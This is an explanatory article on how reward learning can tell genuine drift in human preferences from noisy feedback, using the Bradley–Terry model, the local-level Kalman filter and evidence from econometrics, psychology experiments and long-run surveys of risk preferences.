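# Telling real changes in human preferences apart from noisy feedback in reward learning

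## Real change, noisy answers and a model that holds both

Reward learning means fitting a model of what people want from their ratings, choices or corrections, and then training an AI system to score well on that model. It is a standard stage in building chat assistants, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People give inconsistent feedback. Someone may prefer detailed answers in March and brief ones in June, and may also give two different verdicts on the same answer within an hour. Some of this inconsistency is drift, a real change in what the person wants, which the system should follow while ignoring the rest as error. Drift and error are hard to tell apart because developers can't observe the latent preference, which is what the person actually wants at a given time. They have only the feedback, which is a noisy reading of that preference.

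Suppose a user rates an assistant's long answers once a week, from 1 to 10. In the first eight weeks the ratings are 8, 6, 9, 7, 8, 9, 6 and 7, an average of 7.5. In the next three they are 7, 5 and 6, an average of 6. The user may have come to prefer short answers, or the preference may be unchanged and the lower ratings due to noise, such as a hurried reading or a bad mood. We can't tell which from these ratings alone. If the preference had not changed and each week's error were independent of the last, an ordinary t-test puts the chance of a gap at least this large, in either direction, at a little under one in ten. An engineer therefore risks reacting to noise by shortening the answers now, or continuing to annoy the user for months by waiting.

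People reverse their answers often enough for this to matter in practice. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 such comparisons, and the same six appeared twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions, over a period of up to two weeks, had all passed the study's attention checks. They still changed their answer to a repeated comparison around 6 to 20 percent of the time, and did so more often when the choice involved more tradeoffs. This figure combines reversals within a single session, which are unlikely to come from a change in moral views, with reversals across sessions, which might.

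### Rewards from ratings and from comparisons

People can rate one answer on its own, or compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Nathan Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course that almost everyone trains on comparisons and keeps ratings as supplementary data.

To turn comparisons into scores, developers mostly use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a reward, r, and sets the log-odds of choosing A over B equal to the difference between their rewards. In terms of probability:

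P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Suppose that for the user above, a long answer has a reward of 1.2 and a short one has a reward of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that the user picks the long answer. In 100 comparisons, the user picks the short answer about 27 times, even though their preference has not changed. Adding the same number to both rewards doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the difference. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook on the subject, describes the observed choices as a noisy reflection of underlying strengths, so some inconsistency is part of the model.

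To fit the reward model, the developer takes a language model, adds a small layer that outputs a single number for each answer, and adjusts the parameters until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. Each comparison contributes a loss of −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the choice the person made. If the long answer's reward is higher by 1, a vote for it adds a loss of 0.31 and a vote for the short answer adds 1.31. The finished reward model then provides the scores used to train the assistant. The formula for P is convenient and has remained in use, but Lambert, in *Lecture 2* of the same course, calls it "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

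The formula does not include time. As Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, this means that if preferences change while the data are being collected, the change appears as label noise, that is, as errors in the recorded choices, and outdated comparisons count as much as recent ones. Suppose a user makes 100 comparisons while preferring long answers by a margin of 1, then comes to prefer short answers by the same margin and makes 100 more. Long answers win about 73 times in the first batch and 27 times in the second, or 100 times out of 200, so the fixed reward difference that fits best is zero. The fitted model describes a user who does not care about length, although the real user had a preference in both batches.

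The assumption that preferences stay fixed comes from reinforcement learning, which developed around problems where a given action in a given state earns a fixed reward. Lambert observes in *The Nature of Preferences* that human preferences instead "constantly drift". He adds that developers treat successive labels as independent, even though a long run of labeling can itself shift the preference.

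Some recent work on personalized language models drops the assumption. *SPRInG* (2026) treats a user's interactions as noisy and the preferences behind them as gradually changing, so it updates the user's model only on interactions that score as genuine drift. But allowing for change can also make predictions worse. *LATTE* (2026) proves that a plain average of a user's history can predict better than the latest observation when drift is small relative to noise. How much to allow for change therefore depends on the relative size of drift and noise, and measuring that requires a model that includes both.

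### The local-level model

The simplest such model has two lines:

yₜ = θₜ + vₜ (feedback = latent preference + measurement noise)

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + wₜ (latent preference = last period's preference + process noise)

In the example, yₜ is the rating the user gives in week t. The latent preference θₜ is how much the user really likes long answers that week, on the same scale from 1 to 10. The error in that week's rating, vₜ, has mean zero and variance R. The change in the user's liking since the week before, wₜ, has mean zero and variance Q. In the model, both terms are normally distributed and independent, of each other and from week to week.

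R is the variance of the measurement noise, and Q is the variance of the process noise. Their ratio, q = Q/R, is the signal-to-noise ratio. It determines the gain, which is the fraction of the difference between the latest rating and the predicted one that should be added to the estimate. The first eight ratings have a variance of about 1.4, so if the preference didn't change in those weeks, R is about 1.4 and a typical error is 1.2 points. A Q of 0.1 would mean that the preference typically moves 0.3 points in a week, and q would be about 0.07.

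With Q at zero, the preference never changes, and the model reduces to the fixed preference of standard reward learning, observed with error. With R at zero, every rating is exact, so only the latest one matters. Between these extremes, the preference follows a random walk (the model's second line), in which changes accumulate and nothing pulls the level back. A random walk can drift past 10, the top of the rating scale, so the model is best used as an approximation over months, not decades.

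Comparisons need a different first line. Son and colleagues keep the Bradley–Terry formula and let the rewards in it depend on time. The choice probability then accounts for the noise, so there is no separate R. As a result, when the fitted gap between long and short answers shrinks, comparisons about length alone cannot show whether the user cares less about length or is choosing more carelessly.

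Econometricians have used the two-line model for decades. Durbin (2004), in *Introduction to state space time series analysis*, presents it as a special case of the state-space model. A state-space model has an observation equation, which links the data to an unobserved state, and a state equation, which describes how that state changes. His opening example is the monthly number of car drivers killed or seriously injured on British roads between 1969 and 1984. The model has separate terms for the slow trend, the winter peak, the seat-belt law of February 1983 and the random error. The rival Box–Jenkins method removes trend and season by working with differences between observations. A state-space model estimates them directly, which is preferable when the trend is the object of interest. It also easily handles missing observations, such as a week in which the user gives no rating.

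Trend growth raises the same question as the falling ratings. US output per head grew by an average of 2.46 percent a year from 1947 to 1970 and by 1.22 percent from 1970 to 1995. The underlying rate may have fallen, or a very noisy series may have happened to run high and then low. Stock and Watson's 1998 paper *Median Unbiased Estimation of Coefficient Variance in a Time-Varying Parameter Model* fitted a local-level model to the quarterly figures, in a version that lets errors carry over from one quarter to the next. The estimated trend depended on the process noise, measured as the standard deviation of the quarterly change in the trend, even though the growth figures were the same each time. One standard estimator put the process noise at exactly zero, which made the trend a flat 1.80 percent throughout. At 0.13 percentage points, the largest of Stock and Watson's own point estimates,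 the trend averaged 2.16 percent in the earlier period and 1.47 percent in the later one. At 0.62, the upper end of a 90 percent confidence interval, it went from 2.43 percent to 1.23 percent, nearly the whole of the raw fall.

### Why the two noises can be separated

Both kinds of noise make the ratings more variable, so their overall spread doesn't show how much each contributes. A real change in preference carries over into later ratings, whereas an error affects only the rating in which it occurs. If the user misreads an answer and gives it a 5, the mistake doesn't affect next week's rating. If the user has come to like long answers less, next week's rating starts from the lower level, and so does the one after that.

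When a user gives two ratings k weeks apart, the errors in the ratings add 2R to the variance of the difference between them, however long the gap. Drift in the preference adds kQ, so the total is kQ + 2R. For example, one user's preference may drift (Q = 0.1, R = 1.4), while another's is fixed but their ratings are slightly noisier (Q = 0, R = 1.45). For ratings one week apart, the variance is 2.9 for both users. For the drifting user it rises to 4.0 at twelve weeks and 8.0 at a year, while for the other it stays at 2.9. Errors also make consecutive weekly changes tend to go in opposite directions. A rating that is too low by accident produces a drop and then, on average, a rebound, which gives one week's change and the next a covariance of −R. Process noise adds nothing to that covariance, because a real drop does not make a rebound more likely.

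Holston, Laubach and Williams (2023) relied on this logic in *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest After COVID-19*, when the pandemic pushed output and inflation far outside their usual range. The natural rate is the interest rate consistent with stable inflation and output at its potential, and their model ties it to trend growth, which follows a random walk. For 2020 to 2022, they allowed a larger variance for the transitory shocks but did not change the variance of the permanent ones. If the swings had lasted, the Kalman filter, which updates the estimate after each new observation, would still have eventually assigned them to the latent trend.

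The simple argument does not cover errors that persist from one period to the next. Shutdowns and reopenings came in sequence, so each quarter's disturbances resembled the previous quarter's, and the usual assumption of independent errors failed. Holston and colleagues added a separate shock, persistent but temporary, to absorb these disturbances. A month of overwork could similarly lower all of the user's ratings before they recover. Such a month would produce three low ratings in a row, which is a reason to trust the t-test above even less than its result suggests.

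A longer record also doesn't help if the feedback barely depends on the preference. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes quarterly estimates from this natural-rate model, but Fiorentini, Galesi and colleagues (2026) show in *Unobservable no more* that the model cannot determine the natural rate when output does not respond to the gap between actual and natural interest rates. Even someone who knew every parameter and every shock could not recover it. Similarly, if a user politely rates everything an 8, collecting more ratings won't show whether their preferences have changed.

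### Four sources of inconsistent feedback

The model's two lines represent a change in the person and a momentary error. Inconsistent feedback has at least two other sources, which fit the model less well.

Drift proper is a change in the person, such as when a user starts reading on a phone and wants short answers. This change belongs in wₜ, and the assistant should adapt to it. Even here, the person's choices can be hard to interpret. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to weigh fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on, while others varied with no clear direction. Using fewer features could result from reflection or from weariness with the task, and the choices look much the same either way. The study counts a change caused by reflection as legitimate for an AI system to follow and one caused by weariness as noise.

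A momentary error misstates the user's preference once without changing it, as when the user skims the answer or hits the wrong number. This kind of error contributes only to vₜ, and it averages out.

Sometimes the person giving a rating has no settled preference. A user who has never thought about length will still give a number when asked, based on whatever comes to mind. Such ratings look like a large R, but averaging them need not reveal a hidden preference, because the average may mainly reflect the circumstances in which the user was asked.

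The question can also change. For example, a redesigned form might ask how useful the answer was instead of how much the user liked it, and ratings might fall by a point that day and stay down. Lambert remarks that every interface shapes the preference it captures. In the notation above, the redesign adds a constant c to the first line, giving yₜ = θₜ + c + vₜ. Because c persists, the test that separates real change from error would classify it as real change. Ratings alone are not enough to distinguish a lasting step in c from a lasting step in θₜ. Fiorentini and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which a researcher who has figures for nominal output but none for prices cannot recover real output. A dated log of every change to the rating form would supply the missing information, as a price series would in their example.

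## What goes wrong when drift or noise is set too high or too low

Suppose we know from the log that nobody altered the rating form, so the user's three low ratings reflect either a change in the user or errors. A learner that uses the local-level model can move its estimate part of the way toward each new rating without picking one explanation. Q and R determine how far it moves. The developer has to supply or estimate both numbers, and can set either one too high or too low.

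### One update, step by step

Between ratings, the Kalman filter stores an estimate of the latent preference, m, and a variance, P, which states how far off that estimate is likely to be. Piray and Daw (2020), in *A simple model for learning in volatile environments*, give the update for a random walk observed with noise. When a rating y arrives, the filter makes four calculations:

1. It adds one period of drift to the variance, which gives the predicted variance p = P + Q. The estimate stays at m, because a random walk is as likely to rise as to fall.
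2. It takes the innovation, y − m, the gap between the new rating and the predicted one.
3. It computes the gain, K = p / (p + R), which is larger when the old estimate is uncertain and smaller when ratings are noisy.
4. It moves the estimate to m + K(y − m) and reduces the variance to (1 − K)p.

For the user who rates long answers, the starting estimate is the average of the first eight ratings, 7.5. If the preference didn't change in those weeks, the variance of that average is 1.4/8, or 0.175. With Q at 0.1, the predicted variance for week nine is 0.275 and the gain is 0.275/1.675, or 0.16. The user gives a 7, so the innovation is −0.5 and the estimate drops to 7.42. The next two ratings, 5 and 6, bring it to 6.96 and then 6.76, with a standard error of about half a point. From the same start and with the same ratings, a learner with Q at zero would end at 7.09, the plain average of all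 eleven ratings, and one with Q equal to R would end at 5.96.

For comparisons, Piray and Daw's version for yes-or-no outcomes defines the innovation as the outcome, coded 1 or 0, minus the predicted probability of a 1. If the model gives the long answer a 0.73 chance of being picked, the innovation is 0.27 when the user picks it and −0.73 when the user picks the short one. The update is approximate for this kind of data but exact for ratings with normally distributed errors.

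### The gain in the long run

Over those three weeks the gain rose from 0.16 to 0.21. It keeps rising until each rating removes as much uncertainty as a week of drift adds, and then it stays put. To find that level, it helps to measure all variances in units of R, so that R = 1 and Q = q. The variance after an update, (1 − K)p, is then p/(p + 1), which is the same number as the gain. In the steady state, the next predicted variance is this number plus one more week of drift, so two conditions hold:

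K = p / (p + 1)

p = K + q

Putting the first into the second and multiplying through by p + 1 gives

p² − qp − q = 0, so p = [q + √(q² + 4q)] / 2

For the user in the example, q is about 0.07 and the gain settles at 0.23. If q is 0.01, p is 0.105 and the gain is 0.095. If q is 1, p is 1.618 and the gain is 0.618.

Once the gain K is constant, the estimate is an exponentially weighted average of past ratings. The newest rating has weight K, the one before it K(1 − K), and so on. *Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes* (2026) proves this equivalence. A developer who picks a discount factor for old feedback has therefore implicitly picked a value of q. The half-life of a rating's influence is −log 2 / log(1 − K) (*Exponentially Weighted Moving Models*, 2024), which is about seven ratings when K is 0.095 and less than one when K is 0.618.

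### What a wrong gain costs

Suppose the true q is 0.01 but the developer assumes 1. The filter then runs with a gain of 0.618 where 0.095 would be best. After each update, the error in the estimate has two parts. The old error and the week's drift carry over, reduced by a factor of 1 − K, and the new rating adds K times its own error. In steady state the variance of the estimate therefore satisfies

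P = (1 − K)²(P + q) + K²

This is the one-dimensional case of the covariance update in *Bias-Variance Trade-off in Kalman Filter-Based Disturbance Observers* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024), a paper about estimating unknown forces on machines such as robots. It holds for any gain, even a wrong one. Solving it gives the error variance as the sum of K/(2 − K), which comes from noisy ratings, and (1 − K)²q / [K(2 − K)], which comes from lagging behind the drift.

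| True q | Assumed q | Gain | Variance from noise | Variance from lag | Total | Multiple of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.095 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.618 | 0.447 | 0.002 | 0.449 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.618 | 0.447 | 0.171 | 0.618 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.050 | 4.519 | 4.57 | 7.4 |

These errors are by a factor of 100. Smaller ones do less harm, so a developer mostly needs the right order of magnitude. When the true q is 0.1, assuming a value twice as large or half as large raises the error variance by about 7 percent. A value ten times too large raises it by 72 percent, and one ten times too small raises it by 86 percent.

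Setting the gain too low can lead to larger errors than setting it too high. At worst, a learner with too high a gain copies the latest rating, and its error variance is then R. With too low a gain, the error has no upper limit, because the preference can drift arbitrarily far from an estimate that hardly moves. Judging by squared error alone, a developer who knows nothing about q might therefore prefer too high a gain. But squared error doesn't account for the harm caused by an estimate that jumps around. Li and colleagues observe that many control engineers favor the smoother estimate even though it may be biased, because a noisy one makes a robot less stable and wastes energy. Similarly, an assistant that changes its style every week may annoy its user more than one whose style is consistently a little off.

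A random walk with small steps describes sudden changes poorly, so they need a separate calculation. If a user's preference shifts once and then stays put, on average (1 − K)ⁿ of the gap between the estimate and the new preference remains after n answers, where K is the gain. With a gain of 0.095, the estimate needs about seven answers to close half the gap and 23 to close nine-tenths of it, which takes more than five months for someone who rates once a week. With a gain of 0.618, it closes 62 percent of the gap after one answer and 94 percent after three.

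### Four mistakes and their symptoms

The gain depends only on the ratio of Q to R, so setting Q too high has the same effect on the estimates as setting R too low. However, the accuracy that the filter calculates for those estimates differs between the two mistakes. Developers can tell the mistakes apart by checking the autocorrelation and size of the innovations.

When both Q and R are right, innovations are uncorrelated: this week's says nothing about next week's. With too high a gain, a rating that is accidentally high pulls the estimate up too far, and the next innovation tends to be negative. With too low a gain, the estimate still trails the preference after the update, and the next innovation tends to have the same sign. If p* is the variance that the prediction really has under the gain in use, the correlation between one innovation and the next is

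p* / (p* + R) − K

The fraction is the gain that the prediction's real accuracy would justify. The filter also predicts that its innovations will have a variance of p + R, and comparing this with their real variance is the other way to tell that drift or noise may be set wrong.

| Mistake | True Q, R | Assumed Q, R | Autocorrelation of innovations | Innovation variance, predicted and real | Error variance, stated and real |
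|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q too high | 0.01, 1 | 1, 1 | −0.30 | 2.62, 1.46 | 0.62, 0.45 |
| R too low | 0.01, 1 | 0.01, 0.01 | −0.30 | 0.03, 1.46 | 0.006, 0.45 |
| Q too low | 1, 1 | 0.01, 1 | +0.75 | 1.11, 6.57 | 0.10, 4.57 |
| R too high | 1, 1 | 1, 100 | +0.75 | 111, 6.57 | 9.5, 4.57 |

If Q, the assumed drift variance, is too high, the assistant shortens its answers after one low rating and lengthens them again after a good one. The user notices that the style keeps changing although their preferences haven't, and that a single careless rating visibly changes the answers. The reported error variance is somewhat larger than the actual error variance, so anyone who consults it will at least be cautious.

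Setting R too low produces the same swings as setting Q too high, but the filter also reports an error variance about a seventieth of the real one, because it treats a slip of the finger as a precise reading. An assistant that checks with the user only when this variance is high would adopt the new style without asking. The innovations alternate as they do with a high Q, but their variance is 56 times what the filter predicts.

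When Q is too low, a user who now wants short answers keeps getting long ones and marking them down, with little change from month to month. The innovations have the same sign for weeks at a time and are larger than predicted, while the stated variance remains small.

When R, the assumed feedback noise, is too high, the assistant lags just as badly but reports high uncertainty. If it requests feedback whenever it is uncertain, it keeps asking the user questions but barely adjusts to the answers. The innovations also tend to have the same sign, but they are much smaller than predicted.

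These symptoms take many answers to detect. With n innovations, chance alone produces autocorrelations of roughly 1/√n in either direction, so an autocorrelation of −0.30 is twice that size only after about 43 answers. If the true q is 0.1 and the developer assumes 0.2, the autocorrelation is only −0.08, and detecting it takes more than 600 answers, but that mistake makes the estimates only 7 percent worse. The user's last three innovations, −0.5, −2.4 and −1.0, are far too few to show that the gain is too low, even though they all have the same sign, as a low gain would produce.

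Persistent errors, like those in the month of overwork, also produce positive autocorrelation. Raising Q in response would make the assistant follow that month's ratings more closely, so before deciding that the gain is too low, the developer needs to know whether the ratings later recovered.

### The right gain with the wrong uncertainty

A developer can set both Q and R wrong and still get the right gain if their ratio is correct. If each is a quarter of its true value, for example, every estimate is correct and the innovations are uncorrelated, but the stated variance is a quarter of what it should be. Li and colleagues make the general point that the filter's own variance no longer measures its accuracy when the assumed process noise is wrong, and the same is true when Q and R are wrong together.

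This is harmless if the learner uses only the estimate, but it matters if the learner also uses the variance to decide when to ask again. Suppose the assistant has had a long run of weekly ratings from the user in the example and, to avoid bothering them, stops asking until its standard error reaches one point. With the correct values, Q = 0.1 and R = 1.4, the variance is 0.33 after the last rating and grows by 0.1 a week, so the assistant asks again after seven weeks. If both values are set to a quarter of the correct ones, the computed variance starts at 0.08 and grows by 0.025 a week. The assistant then waits 37 weeks, by which time the real standard error is two points. If both values are four times too large, the computed variance is already 1.3 right after a rating, so the assistant never stops asking.

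The autocorrelation is zero in all these cases, so a developer who checks only that will miss the problem. The variance of the innovations reveals the problem, since it is four times the predicted value in one case and a quarter of that value in the other.

### When the assumed drift is zero

Standard reward learning sets Q to zero, so drift never adds anything back to the variance. Each answer lowers the variance further and has less influence than the one before. Starting from no prior knowledge, the gain on the nth answer is 1/n and the estimate is the plain average of the answers. As the gain falls toward zero, the learner gradually stops updating. If the model assumed any drift, the gain would settle at a level above zero.

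The assistant is slowest to adapt to the users who have given it the most feedback. If a user's preference shifts after 100 answers, it takes another 100 to close half the gap, and after 500 it takes another 500. A new user would not notice anything wrong, because after ten answers the next one still has a weight of one-eleventh.

The actual error can also grow while the error the filter reports shrinks. If the true q is 0.01 and R is 1, the plain average improves for about the first 17 answers, when its error variance reaches 0.11, close to the best possible 0.095. After that, the average gets worse as old answers accumulate. Its error variance is 0.34 after 100 answers and 1.0 after 300, which makes the average of 300 answers no more accurate than the latest answer alone. The filter reports a variance of 0.003 at that point. *LATTE*'s result that averaging can beat the latest observation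 therefore holds only for records up to a certain length, which depends on q.

A developer can end up with Q = 0 without choosing it, because software that estimates Q from a short record of feedback can return exactly zero when the drift is real but small. One of Stock and Watson's estimators returned exactly zero for the drift in US trend growth.

### Learners that cannot represent one of the noises

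A learner can also estimate Q and R as feedback comes in, instead of taking them from the developer. Piray and Daw (2021) built such a learner in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility* to study how people and animals learn from rewards. They call process noise "volatility", measurement noise "stochasticity" and, like most psychologists, the gain a "learning rate". Their learner keeps about 100 candidate pairs of Q and R. After each outcome, it gives more weight to the pairs that predicted the outcome well and runs a separate Kalman update for each pair.

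As with the user's ratings, both noises make outcomes vary more, but process noise raises the correlation between one outcome and the next, and measurement noise lowers it. Piray and Daw used a two-by-two design to test whether their learner could use this difference. The underlying reward followed a random walk with a Q of 0.5 or 1.5, and the outcomes had an R of 1 or 3, but the learner knew none of these values. By the steady-state formula, the best gains are 0.50 with both noises low, 0.69 with only Q high, 0.33 with only R high, and 0.50 with both high. Over 10,000 simulations, the learner's estimates of both noises followed the true pattern, and its gain rose with Q and fell with R, as it should.

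Piray and Daw then disabled one part of the model at a time, by analogy with brain damage. In one "lesioned" model they fixed R at 2, so the learner could adjust only Q. When the true R increased, this learner inferred more drift and raised its gain when it should have lowered it. In the other they fixed Q at 1, so the learner could adjust only R. When the true Q increased, this learner inferred noisier outcomes and lowered its gain when it should have raised it.

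The reversal happens because a learner that can't raise its noise estimate attributes extra rating errors to drift. For the user with Q = 0.1 and R = 1.4, the variance of the difference between ratings one week apart is 2.9. If a reward learner fixes R at 0.5 and chooses Q to match that variance, errors account for only 1.0 of it. The learner attributes the other 1.9 to drift, which is 19 times the true amount, and the gain is 0.82 instead of 0.23. If the user then becomes more careless, the inferred drift rises further. A developer can test for this by adding random errors to a recorded set of ratings and rerunning the learner on them, which should lower the gain if the learner is sound.

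Old animal experiments show why the pattern of surprises matters as well as their number. In work by Hall and Pearce, rats learned that a tone predicted a moderate shock. Rats that then had a few trials without the shock learned faster when it later became stronger. But animals rewarded on only half the trials from the start are slower to stop responding when the rewards end. Piray and Daw's learner reproduces both results because it treats a few surprises after a steady record as evidence of change, and constant irregularity as measurement noise. By the same logic, a sudden 4 from a user who has always given 8s deserves more weight than a 4 from someone whose ratings have always been scattered.

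The evidence that real brains fail as the lesioned models do is weaker. Piray and Daw argue that anxious people underestimate measurement noise and so read chance losses as signs of change. This fits a study of 122 people, in which anxious participants were more likely to switch after a loss. But their explanation also predicts that anxious people generally have higher learning rates, and a smaller study found no significant effect. The best evidence for a reversal comes from rats with damage to the central amygdala, which learned more slowly after a change in what a cue predicted, whereas normal rats learned faster. Piray and Daw acknowledge that they ignored many details of the individual experiments and that many of the results may have other explanations.

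### Whether people tell the two noises apart

Experiments with healthy people have given conflicting answers. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, Pulcu and Browning (2025) had 70 people choose repeatedly between two shapes that brought varying wins and losses. The average outcome jumped every 9 to 15 trials in some 60-trial blocks and stayed constant in others. Outcomes also varied either narrowly or widely around the average, independently of whether it jumped. Pulcu and Browning chose the values so that jumps and noise produced a similar range of outcomes, and participants could tell them apart only by the order in which outcomes occurred. They did not tell participants that there were two kinds of uncertainty.

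Participants raised their learning rates when the average jumped. They did not consistently lower them when outcomes were noisier, and even raised them in blocks with a constant average. An ideal learner facing the same outcomes raised its learning rate for jumps and lowered it for noise. A version that could not track changes in noise overreacted to noise more than participants did, so an inability to track noise does not fully explain their behavior. The version that matched participants best represented both change and noise coarsely, and noise more coarsely than change. It mostly mistook noisy stretches for changing ones. This version also better fitted the pupil sizes of 36 participants, which the researchers used as a sign of how strongly people were revising their beliefs.

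Pulcu and Browning tuned the coarse version to each participant's choices, which partly explains any close match to those choices. The reviewers of *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* asked for a formal comparison that penalizes flexible models, a wider range of alternatives, and a test of whether simpler learning models could explain the pupil data. Pulcu and Browning added more models, but none reproduced the participants' behavior. The journal eLife called the evidence "compelling" in its final assessment, but still listed fuller model comparisons as a possible improvement.

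Foucault, Weber and Hunt's *Environmental dynamics shape human learning* (2025, reviewed by eLife in 2026) reached a more favorable view of human learners. Participants moved a paddle around a ring to catch the next beam from a star. They also chose a wide or narrow paddle, which showed how much scatter they expected. The average direction jumped from time to time in one experiment and drifted in the other, with 30 different people in each. People evidently noticed whether the average direction or the scatter had changed, since they used the wide paddle for only about two beams after the direction jumped but for nearly ten after the scatter increased.

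Foucault and colleagues offer another explanation for Pulcu and Browning's result. Noisier outcomes produce more large errors, and someone who expects occasional jumps should respond strongly to a large error, since it may signal a jump. That person's average learning rate can rise with noise even if their reasoning is sound. For errors of the same size, people in both paddle experiments responded less when the scatter was high. The comparison is imperfect because Foucault and colleagues told their participants how the average and the scatter would change.

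One reviewer of Foucault and colleagues noted that people often didn't move the paddle after a small error. In the experiment with jumps, they left it in place on about 80 percent of the trials with the smallest errors. Averaging these trials with the ones where people moved makes the learning rate appear to rise with error size, even if the person is using a constant gain. The reviewer asked for a comparison with a constant-gain learner that also sometimes stays put. Other reviewers criticized the paper for not fitting models to individuals and for making some claims without statistical tests. The researchers have promised to address all of these criticisms. eLife's assessment calls the paper's evidence "solid" for most conclusions and incomplete for some.

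A much larger study suggests that people differ widely around the average. Fang and Piray (2026), in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, had 2,532 people catch bags of coins dropped by a hidden bird. They told participants that the bird moved and that wind blew the bags off course, but not how much of either to expect. On average, people raised their learning rate when the bird moved more and lowered it when the wind was stronger. Only 526 people clearly did both. Another 349 raised their learning rate in strong wind, like the model that cannot represent measurement noise, and 315 lowered it when the bird moved more, like the model that cannot represent drift. About half fitted none of these profiles. Each person completed only four blocks, so some people probably landed in a group by chance.

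The people who misread wind as movement scored higher on anxiety and depression than those who made the opposite mistake, as Piray and Daw's account predicts. But the differences were small, and across the whole sample the response to wind was unrelated to these symptoms. Another study, *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity*, found that learning rates did not generally fall when noise was higher, and found only mixed support for the prediction about anxiety.

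These experiments suggest that people separate change from noise better when they are told that both are present. Like Pulcu and Browning's participants, an engineer looking at a chart of one user's ratings usually hasn't been told this. If the chart seems to show a change, the engineer should compute the autocorrelation and size of the innovations before raising Q.

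## How stable measured preferences are over months and years

An engineer has to set the learner's Q before any feedback arrives, and the value of 0.1 in the running example was only an assumption. A better starting value could come from studies that ask the same people the same questions months or years apart. Economists and psychologists have run such studies on risk preferences (how willing people are to take risks), time preferences (how patient they are) and social preferences (how much they trust others and share with them).

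### Why economists assume stable tastes

Economists usually start with Q at zero, meaning they assume that preferences don't change. If a household borrows more this year than last, they look for a change in interest rates or income and assume that the household is as patient as before. George Stigler and Gary Becker defended this practice in a 1977 article, *De gustibus non est disputandum* ("there is no disputing about tastes"). *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences* (Meier and Sprenger, 2015) gives Stigler and Becker's key point, which is that explaining new behavior by new preferences leaves too many degrees of freedom. If economists can cite a change of taste whenever a prediction fails, their theory fits any behavior and so predicts nothing. The assumption was meant to make economists look for observable causes. It wasn't based on retesting people's preferences, and as late as 2002,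 a review of research on time preferences found no long-term studies that could show whether they were stable.

Behavior can change a lot while tastes stay fixed. Chuang and Schechter (2015) make this point with a formula in *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences*, and a numerical example can illustrate it. Suppose someone values a total amount of money c at −1/c, a standard form of risk aversion, and can have either 50 for certain or a coin toss for 20 or 100. If they already have 50, the certain amount is better (−0.0100 against −0.0105). If they have 200, the coin toss is slightly better (−0.0039 against −0.0040). An observer who doesn't know about the extra money would conclude that this person had become more willing to take risks. Chuang and Schechter also describe a study of low-income Americans, who were equally patient about non-monetary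 rewards before and after payday but more impatient about money before it, probably because they were short of cash.

On this view, a user who starts reading on a phone and wants shorter answers still has the same taste for readable text. It makes sense to call the change drift, but a developer who records which device the user is on can predict it.

### What 358 measures of risk taking show

The largest body of evidence is about risk. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled 33 long-running surveys with 579,114 respondents and 358 measures. In some measures, people describe themselves, for example by saying whether they are generally willing to take risks. In others, they report how often they do risky things, such as how many drinks they had in the past week. A third type, behavioral tasks, has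 people choose between lotteries or pump up a simulated balloon that may burst. Bagaïni and colleagues calculated 74,264 retest correlations between people's responses and the same people's responses up to 20 years later.

Random error and real change both lower a retest correlation but, as with the user's weekly ratings, only the effect of real change grows with the interval. The model that Bagaïni and colleagues used, Meta-analytic Stability and Change, relies on this difference. It can be written as

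r(t) = rel × [1 − change × (1 − sᵗ)]

Here r(t) is the correlation between answers t years apart, and rel is the reliability, the share of the variance between people that is not random error. The parameter "change" is the share of that reliable variance that comes from factors that can change, and s is the correlation between those factors and themselves a year later. The part in brackets is the stability, which is what the correlation would be without measurement error.

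If half of the reliable variance can change and s is 0.8, stability is 0.90 after one year, 0.66 after five and 0.55 after ten, and it never falls below 0.5. The local-level model has no such floor because it is a random walk.

The estimated reliability was 0.61 for self-described risk taking (95 percent interval 0.52 to 0.70), 0.60 for the reported frequency of risky acts (0.42 to 0.78) and 0.25 for behavioral tasks (0.17 to 0.34). Reliability varied most by topic for reported frequency, from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for unethical acts. It ranged only from 0.52 for risks at work to 0.66 for recreation in self-descriptions, and from 0.21 for insurance to 0.33 for investment in tasks. Measures with several items were considerably more reliable than those with one. The tasks were the least reliable even though most of them combine many choices.

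The three kinds of measure differed much less in how preferences changed. Bagaïni and colleagues plot the estimates of "change" and s, and describe them in words as showing some change alongside long-term stability. Retest correlations fell substantially over longer intervals. The drop was less visible for tasks because a correlation that starts at 0.25 has little room to fall.

Self-descriptions were most stable in middle age and less stable among the young and the old. Reports of drinking, smoking and drug use followed a similar pattern, but behavioral tasks showed no clear age pattern. Stability hardly differed between men and women on any measure.

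Elapsed time explained only 6.8 percent of the variance in retest correlations, compared with 13.5 percent for the subject of the question and 18.8 percent for the survey it came from. A developer trying to predict how consistent someone's answers will be would therefore learn more from the subject and the survey than from the time elapsed.

### What a low retest correlation means

Suppose people take a behavioral task twice and nobody's preference changes in between. If the scores have a variance of 1 and the reliability is 0.25, real differences between people account for 0.25 of the variance and error for 0.75. Only the real differences carry over to the second test, so the two sets of scores correlate at 0.25. If preferences do change, the correlation is the reliability multiplied by the stability:

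| Measure | Correlation with no real change | With stability of 0.8 | With stability of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-described risk taking | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Reported frequency of risky acts | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Behavioral tasks | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

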